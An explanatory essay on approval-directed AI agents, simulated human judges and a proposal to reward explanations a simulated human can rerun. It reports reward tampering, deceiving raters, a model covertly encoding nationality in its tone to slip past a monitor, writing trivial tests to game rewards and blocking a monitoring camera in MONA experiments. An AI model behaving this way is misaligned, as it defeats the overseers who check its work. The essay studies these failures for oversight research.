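# Rewarding AI for explanations that a simulated human can check and rerun, and the problem of true but incomprehensible concepts

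## Why an AI's plans might be judged by a simulated human

In AI safety research, a simulated human is a model, usually a learned one, that stands in for a human evaluator and judges an AI's plans, including any experiments it proposes to run. It is studied as a form of oversight, a way for people to keep control of systems that may come to know more than they do. A simulated human could score far more plans than any person could, and do so before the AI acts on them. But it shares the limits of the person it imitates. An AI that invents new science may propose experiments in terms nobody has met before, and the simulated human must then approve or refuse something it cannot understand. One suggestion, from a March 2026 forum comment, is to reward the AI for explanations that the simulated human can follow well enough to rerun the experiments.

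Why anyone would want such a judge in the first place goes back to an older problem with reward.

### Reward and wireheading

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each step and chooses actions to maximize the total. An agent that plans predicts where each course of action would lead and compares the totals. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a number. The literature on this problem uses "reward function" and "utility function" roughly interchangeably.

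The program that computes the reward runs on a computer the agent can act on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the reward the designers intended from the reward the agent observes. A capable enough agent can raise the observed reward by rewriting the program and leave the intended task undone. Raising the measured reward by tampering with whatever produces it, including a human who gives it, is called wireheading. In the classic case, from 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that worked the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. Exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward function is a different failure, because the agent leaves the function unchanged.

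Everitt and colleagues analyse agents defined as reward maximisers. Researchers disagree about how well this describes models trained with reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the reward and doesn't necessarily produce an agent that aims for reward. The designs below matter most for systems that plan towards a score.

### Four ways to score a plan

Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) sets out four designs, in two pairs, that differ in who scores a plan and when. It follows Abram Demski's discussion in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018).

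In a simplified version of a toy world that Everitt and colleagues use, a robot can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. Its utility function adds one point for each diamond in the area and subtracts one for each rock.

Suppose the robot maximises the output of its utility function, even if the function has changed by the time it gives that output. Pushing in the diamond alone earns 1 point. If the robot first edits the function so that each rock also earns a point, pushing in everything earns 3, so it edits the function. Demski calls this "the easy problem of wireheading".

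The easy problem can be solved by scoring plans with the current reward function. The robot still predicts that making the edit would lead to one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, but it scores that future with the present, unedited function, which returns −1. No rule against tampering is needed, because tampering scores badly. Demski calls this design the observation-utility agent. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an ordinary agent deciding at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that time. The repaired agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses the setting at time k throughout, so it no longer gains anything by changing Θ in its own favour.

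Most tasks worth giving to an AI have no such formula, so designers have a person judge the results. Suppose a foreman inspects the goal area each evening and rates the day's work by the same rule, adding a point for each diamond and subtracting one for each rock. A robot that maximises this rating can now coat the rocks in glass so that the foreman mistakes them for diamonds, counts three diamonds and gives a 3. Demski calls this "the hard problem of wireheading", which covers every way of deceiving or manipulating the rater.

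Byrnes's fourth design makes the same repair as before, but with the person in place of the function. The robot describes its plan to the foreman in the morning, before doing anything. "Coat the rocks in glass so that you mistake them for diamonds" gets −1 at best, because the foreman hears it before being fooled. This is an approval-directed agent, which picks the action its evaluator would approve of now instead of planning to obtain approval later.

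| What the agent maximises | Push in the diamond only | Tamper, then push in everything |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the function after the plan | 1 | 3 |
| Score from the present function | 1 | −1 |
| The foreman's rating in the evening | 1 | 3 |
| The foreman's verdict in the morning | 1 | −1 |

Everitt and colleagues show that using the present function removes the motive to tamper only under certain conditions. For instance, the function must score states of the world rather than its own settings, and nothing else in the world may respond to it directly. If other parties can read the function, the agent may edit the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

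How an agent plans also affects whether it gets corrected. In one version of the toy world, the function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and a user will fix it if the agent walks past. An agent that foresees how the fix would change its later choices avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its present function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and ends up collecting diamonds.

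In theory, an approval-directed agent handles correction differently. Paul Christiano developed the idea in his alignment work in the 2010s. His *Approval directed agents* describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, that estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Whether Arthur may be redesigned, or even given a new overseer, depends on whether Hugh would approve of the change. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applies the same reasoning to an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn more exactly what the user wants. An agent designed only to gather information might see merit in this, but an approval-directed agent would reject it simply because the user would disapprove.

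Christiano and Demski both have Hugh rate individual actions, while Byrnes speaks of plans. The difference matters if the AI searches through a huge number of long plans, since some may win approval because their descriptions sway the evaluator. Having him judge a plan before it is carried out protects his judgment from the plan's consequences, but not from a manipulative description.

Byrnes thinks people already show that the design can work in an intelligent mind. His character Alex admires someone named Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But the plan appals the Hugh in Alex's imagination as soon as Alex thinks of it, so Alex usually drops it. The imagined Hugh plays the same role as the foreman in the morning.

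This is decent evidence that such a mechanism can exist, and Byrnes does not claim more than that. In the discussion under his post, he also concedes that although a string theorist may behave well because of what an admired cartoon character would think, the character cannot assess string theory. An imagined judge can therefore assess whether a plan is honest without being able to assess whether its physics is right.

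### Why the judge cannot be an actual person

Taken literally, the approval-directed design has a human read each plan as the AI comes up with it. Byrnes gives two reasons why this cannot happen.

One reason to simulate the human is the number of plans to be judged. On an ordinary day, a person considers several plans a second, most of them trivial and quickly forgotten. An AI doing many person-years of useful work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. At one minute per plan, a billion evaluations would take about 17 million hours, or more than 8,000 people working full time for a year. A trillion would take over eight million people the same time.

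The other is language, because the AI forms its plans in terms of its world-model, the internal representation it uses to predict what will happen, and the parts of that model may not correspond to words a person knows. Byrnes expects that inspecting even one plan would be slow and might be impossible.

Christiano allowed for the first point from the start. His Hugh "doesn't actually rate actions". Instead, Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them in a hypothetical process. The real Hugh is free to do other things, so one person can oversee many agents. But something has to make the predictions, so the evaluator becomes a learned model of what Hugh would say.

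### Two problems with the substitute

In 2018, Demski raised two problems with approval-directed agents. The first was "how do we trust the learned model of human evaluation itself". The second was how to make such an agent competitive with systems that plan ahead, given the obvious advantages of planning.

Byrnes restates both. He keeps the first close to the original, asking what happens when the learned substitute's judgement differs from the real human's. How far simulated people differ from real ones is an empirical question, but Demski's essay gives a reason to expect trouble even with careful training. If a system is taught what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled, the hypothesis "a bridge gets built" fits the labels well. The hypothesis "the people training this system labelled it as a bridge" fits at least as well, and better wherever the labellers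 made mistakes. More examples cannot separate the two, because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative. A judge that has learned the wrong hypothesis will therefore match every label in its training data.

Demski tentatively suggests fixing this by having people give feedback on the system's hypotheses as well as its examples, including cases set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. He says this would require the AI to explain its learned models in terms people can understand, which he calls "its own pandora's box".

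Retraining the judge as the AI learns does not solve the problem either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), a follow-up to the March post, Byrnes describes a dilemma for any system whose reactions come from labelled data. If the updates continue, new technology eventually creates situations where the labels no longer track what people meant by them. If the updates stop, the AI's picture of the world keeps changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but reluctantly leans towards continued updating. He has also become less keen on motives built around one person's approval. He argues that an AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants eventual approval has reason to brainwash them. He now prefers the idea of an AI that has its own dislike of being confused and takes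 pride in finding things out and telling people about them.

Byrnes's second problem concerns the overseer's knowledge, whereas Demski was worried about foresight. A chess program that searches ahead will give up its queen for a checkmate nine moves later, but a program that plays whichever move its overseer rates highest will do so only if the overseer can see the checkmate coming. Byrnes calls his problem an "alignment tax", the usual term for capability or resources given up to make a system safer. An AI that works for the foreman's evening rating can use science he has never heard of, provided he likes the result. If a copy of the foreman is inside the planning loop, every idea has to make sense to him before it has produced any results.

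Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and is deciding whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". He made the phrase up from real physics and chemistry terms, and it names nothing in existing science. A real discovery could be just as unfamiliar to an overseer. The simulated human doesn't know what the phrase means, so it cannot tell whether this is the most promising line of research in the field or a string of impressive words.

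The worry predates Byrnes's version. Christiano wrote that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions "is limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because an action has to look good to both of them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or keep refusing such proposals and give up a large space of things the AI could have done.

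Christiano's answer was to make Hugh more capable. The hypothetical Hugh can think about a decision for much longer than the real one could. He can have powerful computers and many assistants, and he can examine Arthur's reasoning in small pieces, rating each choice about which chess lines to explore instead of rating only the final move. One approval-directed system can also help oversee its successor. Christiano developed this last idea into Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). In IDA, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the assistant.

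Byrnes does not think these algorithms would work very well, and his title addresses people who share that doubt. He wants to keep the approval-directed idea without relying on the algorithms meant to implement it. Part of his case bears directly on simulated humans. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people does not give it their ability to learn new concepts over weeks and months. He imagines training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts). He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. His reason is that eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has to work through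 all these concepts again each time it produces a word, whereas a human student learns them once, over a few months, and retains them.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, and several readers disagreed with him. One replied that a model can write explanations that it quickly absorbs in later steps, and that further training could make it much better at this. Another pointed to a method from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into an update to a model's weights. Byrnes did not consider this the kind of learning he meant.

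The dispute matters for the nanotechnology example because a real physicist who met an unfamiliar resonance could study it. If Byrnes is right, a simulated physicist built by imitation, with its weights fixed, would understand the resonance no better on the thousandth reading than on the first, so Christiano's offer of more time to think would help it much less than it would help the person it replaces.

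## The proposal, and what checking and rerunning would involve

The proposal is a two-sentence postscript to a reader's comment on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. The commenter suspects that Demski's two problems "can be partially solved" by rewarding the AI when the simulated human understands its explanations well enough to rerun the experiments.

The commenter gives the reason in the second sentence. The simulated human may not understand Byrnes's "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", but the AI was not born with the concept either. The commenter infers that the concept either is nonsense, like the torsion fields of pseudoscience, or arose "through some interaction of other concepts which are hopefully closer to being comprehensible". If it is nonsense, the simulated human should reject the plan. Otherwise, the AI could lead the simulated human through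 those other concepts until the strange one made sense, though the commenter does not state this last step.

The starting point is right, since a neural network begins with random weights and acquires all its concepts during training. But this doesn't separate good concepts from bad ones, because nonsense, including Byrnes's made-up phrase, also arises from the interaction of other concepts. A simulated human that learns where a concept came from therefore still needs a test that an empty concept would fail, and the only candidate in the postscript is rerunning the experiment. It is also uncertain whether concepts always break down into simpler ones, hence the word "hopefully."

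The commenter also doesn't say what should happen when the simulated human cannot tell which case it is in. The cautious rule is to refuse any plan whose central concept is still opaque after the explanation. This has the same drawback Christiano saw in refusing the inscrutable accelerator design, although the reward reduces it a little by giving the AI a reason to try again with a better explanation.

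Of Demski's two problems, the idea most obviously helps with competitiveness, at least in Byrnes's version. If the simulated human's ignorance holds the AI back, teaching the simulated human should help. It is less clear how explanations would help with the other problem, that the learned judge may differ from the real person. Perhaps the hope is that experiments would sometimes expose a bad judge because their results don't depend on the judge's opinion, but that works only if the results come from outside the judge.

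### Unpacking a real phrase

Surface plasmon resonance is a real effect that laboratories routinely use to measure how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins, but the term sounds about as strange as Byrnes's invention to anyone who has not studied optics.

An AI could explain it starting from school physics. A metal contains electrons that are free to move. At the metal's surface they can slosh back and forth together, making a wave called a surface plasmon that travels along the surface. Light is also a wave, and if its pattern matches that of the electrons, it drives them, much as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The light loses energy to the electrons, so less of it reflects.

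The measurement needs a glass prism with a gold film about 50 nanometres thick on one face. The experimenter shines a red laser through the glass onto the gold, turns the prism and records how bright the reflection is. At one particular angle θ the reflection almost disappears. Theory gives the angle as

n sin θ = √( εₘ ε_d / (εₘ + ε_d) )

where n is the refractive index of the glass, and εₘ and ε_d describe how the gold and the material on its far side respond to an electric field. With common optical glass (n = 1.515) and gold under red light (εₘ about −11.7), the dip should come near 44° if the far side is air (ε_d = 1) and near 72° if it is water (ε_d = 1.77). If the experimenter turns the light's polarisation by 90°, the dip should vanish. Each of these predictions could have turned out wrong.

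The terms in the invented phrase can also be defined individually. A metastable state lasts a while without being the most stable one. Covalent bonds join atoms that share electrons, a plasma is a gas whose atoms have lost some of their electrons, and a flux is a flow through an area. These definitions don't combine into an explanation, though a careless judge might accept them as one. They don't specify what is oscillating, what drives it or which instrument would respond, so a simulated human should ask about those details. An AI optimizing only for approval could make up these answers too, including a formula and an angle, and someone would then have to do the experiment to check them.

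However, people can repeat an experiment without understanding it. In 1902 the physicist Robert Wood reported unexpected bright and dark bands in light reflected from finely ruled metal gratings. Other people could see the bands too, but physicists took decades to explain them as the effect of waves at the metal's surface, called plasmons. A simulated human in 1903 could have rerun Wood's experiment successfully without learning what caused the bands.

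### Three possible rewards

The postscript contains no training procedure, so the one described here is a reconstruction. The AI submits a plan p with an explanation e, which describes an experiment and reports its result r. The simulated human, H, reads both and gives a score, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. The score could measure at least three things.

The simplest is whether the simulated human approves:

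Approval reward = P(H approves | p, e)

The AI can raise this number with better science or with persuasive tricks such as flattery, false confidence and impressive jargon. It can also find wording that exploits a quirk of the learned model but would not impress a real person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this kind of failure, in which the main system exploits a helper model meant to train or check it. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because the main system has a strong incentive to find the helper's weaknesses.

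Developers sometimes hide persuasive commentary from a judge. In one task in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a language model scores each solution with all the commentary removed, to reduce bias. That precaution can't be used here, because the simulated human needs the commentary to know what the resonance is.

A second possibility is to measure whether the explanation taught the simulated human anything. Someone prepares questions qᵢ about the plan, with correct answers aᵢ, and the simulated human answers them with and without the explanation:

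Question reward = average of [ P(H answers aᵢ | qᵢ, p, e) − P(H answers aᵢ | qᵢ, p) ]

If the simulated human answers correctly 40% of the time before reading the explanation and 70% after, the reward is 0.3. An AI that can guess the questions will put the answers in the explanation. It can also write the plan obscurely, which lowers the first score and leaves more room for improvement.

The more serious difficulty is who supplies the correct answers. If the AI does, the reward measures whether the simulated human has come to agree with the AI. Similarly, reading an astrology handbook would greatly improve someone's score on questions about Scorpios if astrologers marked the answers. It would be better to ask about measurements that the explanation doesn't mention, such as which way the dip moves when alcohol replaces the water.

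The reward closest to the postscript's wording pays for a repeated result:

Rerun reward = 1 if |r′ − r| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here r′ is the result the simulated human gets by following the explanation, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The AI can collect this reward by reporting something that would have happened anyway, such as that gold reflects light. It can write instructions that guarantee the answer, such as telling the experimenter to adjust the instrument until it reads 44°. Or it can attach a false theory to a real effect, as anyone could have done with Wood's bands. To prevent at least the first two, someone other than the AI should choose δ and decide which variations to try.

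The commenter asks for both understanding and rerunning, so the closest match may be a reward given only when the scores on the questions and the rerun are both high. This would rule out a recipe with no theory behind it, since it would fail the questions, and a theory that predicts nothing, since there would be no result to repeat. Requiring both scores helps little if the AI can influence the rerun's result.

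### Where the rerun takes place

A simulated human can't physically carry out an experiment, so it is unclear what rerunning one would mean. It could imagine the experiment, use the AI's own world-model to predict the result, run the experiment in a sandbox (here, a software simulator kept apart from the AI), or have people run it in a real laboratory.

The choice determines how much a successful rerun is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

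odds(sound | pass) = odds(sound) × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | empty)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in ten strange concepts is sound, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If sound concepts pass a test 80% of the time and empty ones pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability that the concept is sound from 10% to 64%. If both kinds pass 90% of the time, a pass doesn't change the probability. The important number is therefore how often empty concepts pass.

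Nonsense would easily pass a check done only in the simulated human's imagination. If it has never come across the effect, it will tend to expect whatever the explanation tells it to expect. It could still find contradictions and check the arithmetic, for example by working out for itself that the formula gives 44°. This would test the derivation but not whether the world behaves that way.

The AI's world-model may contain much better physics, but it will also contain the AI's mistakes. If the AI believes in an empty concept, its model will predict the effect. Tampering is also a problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions interfere with the cameras. Similarly, a simulated human who sees only the predicted reading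 of a light detector can't tell a real dip in light from a broken detector, because both produce the same reading.

A sandbox is more independent if other people wrote the simulator. A program that solves the standard equations of electromagnetism, given the measured properties of gold, will produce the dip at 44° even though nobody has programmed the idea of a plasmon into it. That result would be strong evidence to someone who doubted the explanation. The test works because surface plasmons follow from physics already in the simulator. A discovery that needed new physics would fail it, and the AI might find bugs in the simulator that let an empty idea pass.

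The laboratory, the last of the four, is the most independent if people who don't answer to the AI choose the equipment and record the results. But it is far too slow to use on most plans. If the AI needs a billion evaluations, sending one plan in a million to a laboratory would still mean a thousand experiments. Some experiments are also dangerous, so rerunning them carries the risk that the simulated human was supposed to assess. And an approval-directed agent needs a verdict before it acts, while a laboratory result arrives only after someone has acted.

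### Earlier proposals of a similar shape

Researchers had already proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. In Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), a forecaster has a huge set of past questions with known answers and wants to predict the answers to new ones. A neural network trained on this set may learn rules that fit the past questions but fail on new ones. A person would be better at judging which rules are sensible, but cannot read billions of examples.

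Christiano's answer is to search for a text Z, a few pages of background that a person could read before making forecasts. The best Z maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over the examples in D. Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the text, and f is a model trained to predict what a person would answer after taking Z as given. Both terms depend on a simulated human. The first resembles the approval reward and the second resembles the question reward, except that the answers come from history and the AI cannot change them. A persuasive but useless text scores badly on the second term.

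Beth Barnes's simplified account, which named the method "imitative generalization", uses photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be on snow, so the rule "white pixels in the bottom half mean husky" fits them as well as the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". A person who has never seen a husky will still find the second rule more plausible, and can use it to recognise a husky on grass.

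A reader of Barnes's account asked how imitative generalization differed from training an AI to predict the future and penalising explanations that sound fishy. The reply was that the simpler scheme does not force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. In imitative generalization, people use the explanation to make the predictions, so a bad explanation produces bad predictions. The same reply applies to the March proposal. An approval reward lets the AI discover things one way and explain them another, whereas a rerun reward ties the explanation to a result, although still not to the AI's own reasoning.

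Christiano noted that searching for a good Z might be much harder than training a predictor, and that a Z of only a few pages limits how good the forecasts can get. He therefore considered a Z far too long for anyone to read, organised so that each complex object unpacks into slightly simpler ones until a person can read the pieces. This is close to the commenter's hope, but more detailed. In the discussion under his post he was less confident. He wrote that to compete with an ordinary neural network, Z would probably have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and nobody knows how a person would reason with that.

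Imitative generalization benefits from having questions with known answers. A report of a new experiment doesn't come with any, and the AI may know things about the experiment that the overseer doesn't. Researchers call this the problem of informed oversight. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes an overseer B who wants an agent to maximise some utility U and gives it a reward B(y) for each action y. This works if B(y) is an estimate of U(y) whose errors the agent cannot predict. If the agent can predict which actions the overseer will score too high, it will choose those actions. According to the entry, this is hard to prevent even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

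A common example is an agent meant to produce original art. Even an excellent critic overseeing it may not recognise a copy of an obscure painting, whereas the agent knows that it copied. Similarly, the simulated human can't tell through intelligence alone whether the AI measured 44° or made the number up. An independent rerun solves this particular problem, because if someone else also finds the dip, it doesn't matter what the AI did in private.

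Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) tests oversight in which a critic judges behaviour and explanation separately. It describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never include a dog on its own. Several reward functions fit these data. The critic asks the car to explain its reward in a scene with a pedestrian and two dogs, and the car reports a weight of 0.5 for the combination of pedestrian and dogs but only 0.15 for dogs. The critic can see that this car might not stop for a stray dog, and picks a better explanation from the alternatives.

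For simple linear reward functions, each comparison between two randomly generated explanations halves the remaining ambiguity, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of it. In five small test domains, this feedback made the learned rewards more accurate in situations missing from the training data.

But the critic has two advantages over the simulated human. It can draw on knowledge of what dogs are and why cars should stop for them. The system also calculates its explanations directly from the reward function, so the weights must match what the function does, whereas nothing similar guarantees that an AI's paragraph about flux resonances is accurate.

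### What MONA's experiments found

The experiments that bear most directly on the rerun come from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that they liken to Christiano's approval-directed agents. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that pays off later. MONA gives each action credit only for its own reward,

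r(MONA) = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Planning ahead comes from the overseer's foresight. This is the foreman's morning verdict turned into a training method.

In one experiment, a language model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

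With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The model had learned to covertly signal nationality through its tone. One pair of applications concerned a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh (accept), the rewritten version called the debt-to-income ratio "very low". When the teacher was English (reject), it said the same figures left "very little disposable income". Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the model's score. Under MONA, swapping them made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could from the permitted information.

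A second experiment had the model write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on proper tests the researchers had held back. In a small grid world, a fully myopic MONA agent did not learn to block the camera that monitored it, while agents trained over a longer horizon did.

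Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval in the loan task. They had a second model, whose weights they had frozen, read the rewritten application and decide on the loan, and they used the outcome as the approval instead of a language model's rating. The first model went back to cheating by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its text, and the frozen model detected it and used it in its decision.

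The rerun reward is nearly the same as the setup in the loan experiment, with an explanation in place of the application and a simulated human in place of the frozen model. In both, one model writes a text, a fixed reader acts on it, and the writer is rewarded if the reader reaches the right result. The loan experiment suggests that the writer may learn to steer the reader towards that result with hints that a monitor would miss. The simulated human would then "repeat" the experiment described in the explanation without understanding it. The incentive is the same, but one experiment with a rigged data set cannot establish how often this would happen with scientific explanations.

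Farquhar and colleagues also rank six ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. Near the top is an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. Fourth is an overseer who completes the task in a simulator or in reality and bases approval on the result, because the agent can nudge the overseer into unknowingly finishing a trick. A rerun by a simulated human falls into this fourth category. The ranking also casts doubt on one of the aids Christiano originally listed for the hypothetical Hugh in *Approval directed agents*, the benefit of hindsight, which is safe only if it doesn't come from outcomes that the agent can influence.

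MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as giving a misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely. They also accept that MONA would probably have missed AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts at the time. MONA therefore does not remove Byrnes's alignment tax, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using MONA only for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

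This assumes a reasonably good source of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with learned ones. Ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of cases, while training with either the ideal overseer or the best learned one produced none. But the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time under the ideal overseer and only 11.9% of the time under the learned one. The learned overseer therefore avoided cheating mainly by producing an agent that rarely did the task, though these were short pilot runs and the agents had probably not trained for long enough.

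### Does imagined approval ever get corrected?

A reader of *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raised the more basic objection that Alex, who in Byrnes's example does what he imagines Hugh would want, has no way to find out if the imagined Hugh is wrong. The reader saw "no feedback loop to correct it" if imagined approval drifts away from what is good.

Byrnes replied that his post contained no plan for aligning AI and that he had none. He studies human motives as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn a principle that an engineer might use in a different form. For that purpose, it is enough that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will ever know. He added that such a self-image grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval, which means some correction took place earlier. But he didn't say what would correct the imagined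 judge afterwards. Another reader suspected that the surrounding culture limits imagined approval much as a group limits its members, an answer that would be hard to apply to a judge inside an AI.

Laboratory reruns could supply part of the missing correction, because they can show that the simulated human was wrong about a resonance, though not that it has the wrong values. The results are hard to use without teaching the AI to manipulate them. One option is to base the training reward on the verdict the simulated human gives before the experiment, and use the laboratory only to decide whether the plan goes ahead. The AI would then get no direct reward for rigging a rerun. Some pressure to rig reruns would remain, because developers who keep only the versions of an AI whose plans pass are also selecting for whatever gets a plan through the laboratory.

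## Whether every true concept can be broken down into steps a person can follow

The March proposal depends on the hope that every sound concept, however strange, comes from other concepts that are easier to understand. Even if that is true, the simulated human may be unable to get from the easy concepts to the strange one, because there can be far more steps between them than anyone could read.

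### A trillion symbols or forty lessons

Take a basic term that the simulated human already knows. Define a first new concept as a combination of two copies of that term, a second concept as a combination of two copies of the first, and so on. If L(n) is the number of basic terms it takes to write out the nth concept in full, then

L(0) = 1 and L(n) = 2 × L(n − 1), so L(n) = 2ⁿ

Written out in full, the tenth concept takes 1,024 terms, or about two pages. The fortieth takes about 1.1 trillion, and a person reading ten terms a second without a break would need about 3,500 years to finish. Yet a teacher could explain the fortieth concept in forty lessons, because each lesson defines one concept and mentions only the one before it.

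Computer engineering is a little like this. Engineers build logic gates from transistors, adders from gates, and processors from adders and other parts, and programmers work several layers above that. A spreadsheet could in principle be described in terms of transistors, but that description wouldn't help anyone check whether the spreadsheet was right.

The forty lessons work because the student keeps each concept and builds on it. A simulated human with fixed weights could read all forty definitions at once, since they would fit on a page or two, but would have to start again for every plan. If Byrnes is right that such a model would not learn linear algebra from reading alone, a concept can break down completely into familiar terms and still be incomprehensible to an evaluator that isn't allowed to learn.

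Misunderstandings also accumulate across lessons. If each of the forty lessons depends on the one before, and a student understands each correctly 99% of the time, the student gets through all forty correctly 67% of the time. At 98% per lesson, the figure drops to 45%.

Human experts face a similar gap when they try to justify their answers to other people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. It concludes that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts make the argument much shorter, and the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience, not because they follow from simpler principles. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*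 describes the same gap for machines, where a computation may be short if an AI judges the steps but too long for the AI to write out if a person has to judge them.

### Teaching the simulated human without manipulating it

The obvious remedy is to let the simulated human learn, but this also lets the AI change its own judge. After forty lessons, or forty sessions of propaganda, the simulated human may approve a plan that it would have refused at the start. Comparing its verdicts before and after does not show whether it was taught or manipulated, and freezing its weights rules out teaching along with much of the manipulation. A design that allows teaching therefore needs some way to distinguish it from manipulation.

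One idea that Christiano and colleagues sketch in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* is for a person to consider the versions of themselves that could exist a day from now and pick the one whose judgment they would most trust. That version picks the next, and so on, so each choice covers only a small change. They had in mind real people living alongside a powerful AI, but the same method could be applied to a simulated human taking lessons. The untaught human would decide whether to trust the version that had taken the first lesson, and that version would decide about the second. This way, nobody would have to assess lesson forty without having taken the earlier ones.

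Small errors could build up along this chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since their everyday choices shape who they become. The reply is less convincing when a single AI writes every lesson, because the errors could all be in the same direction.

Each of these small checks can also miss something. A person can tell whether they have eaten today, but may not be able to tell whether a clever conversation has shifted their values. The appendix imagines a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips, and no step along the way looks wrong. But the viewer could have watched many other advertisements that seemed just as acceptable beforehand, and almost none would have led to paperclips. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest distrusting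 a conclusion that people reach in only a few of the futures that looked equally good in advance, a test that doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works.

To apply this to the nanotechnology example, the AI could teach many copies of the simulated human in different ways, and the overseer could count how many came to accept the resonance. But good teaching is rare too. Most courses that look equally promising to a newcomer might fail to teach quantum mechanics, so the one that succeeded would look like the paperclip advertisement.

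The appendix discusses a similar difficulty. Perhaps people stay sane only in air much like today's, and in most other atmospheres they would go mad too slowly for anyone to notice. Averaging over possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for conditions close to those people are adapted to. For lessons, that might mean using only methods that human teachers already use. This would exclude many tricks, but it might also exclude the only good way to teach a concept that no human teacher has ever had.

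They also suggest separating the people who judge a possible future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. Similarly, one copy of the simulated human could take the course and then predict new measurements that the AI can't influence, and an untaught copy could compare the predictions with the results. This check protects against empty concepts much better than against changed values, because a course could teach correct physics and still leave the student much less worried about explosions.

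### Are some ideas closed to people?

All of this assumes that a path of lessons exists. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some truths have no such path. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it has no way to form a concept of that property, as a rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can grasp. His main example is consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of that property. He argues that introspection reveals consciousness but not the brain, that studying the brain leads only to more physical concepts, and that neither leads to whatever connects the two. Vlerick and Boudry note in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn also gives free will and the self as examples.

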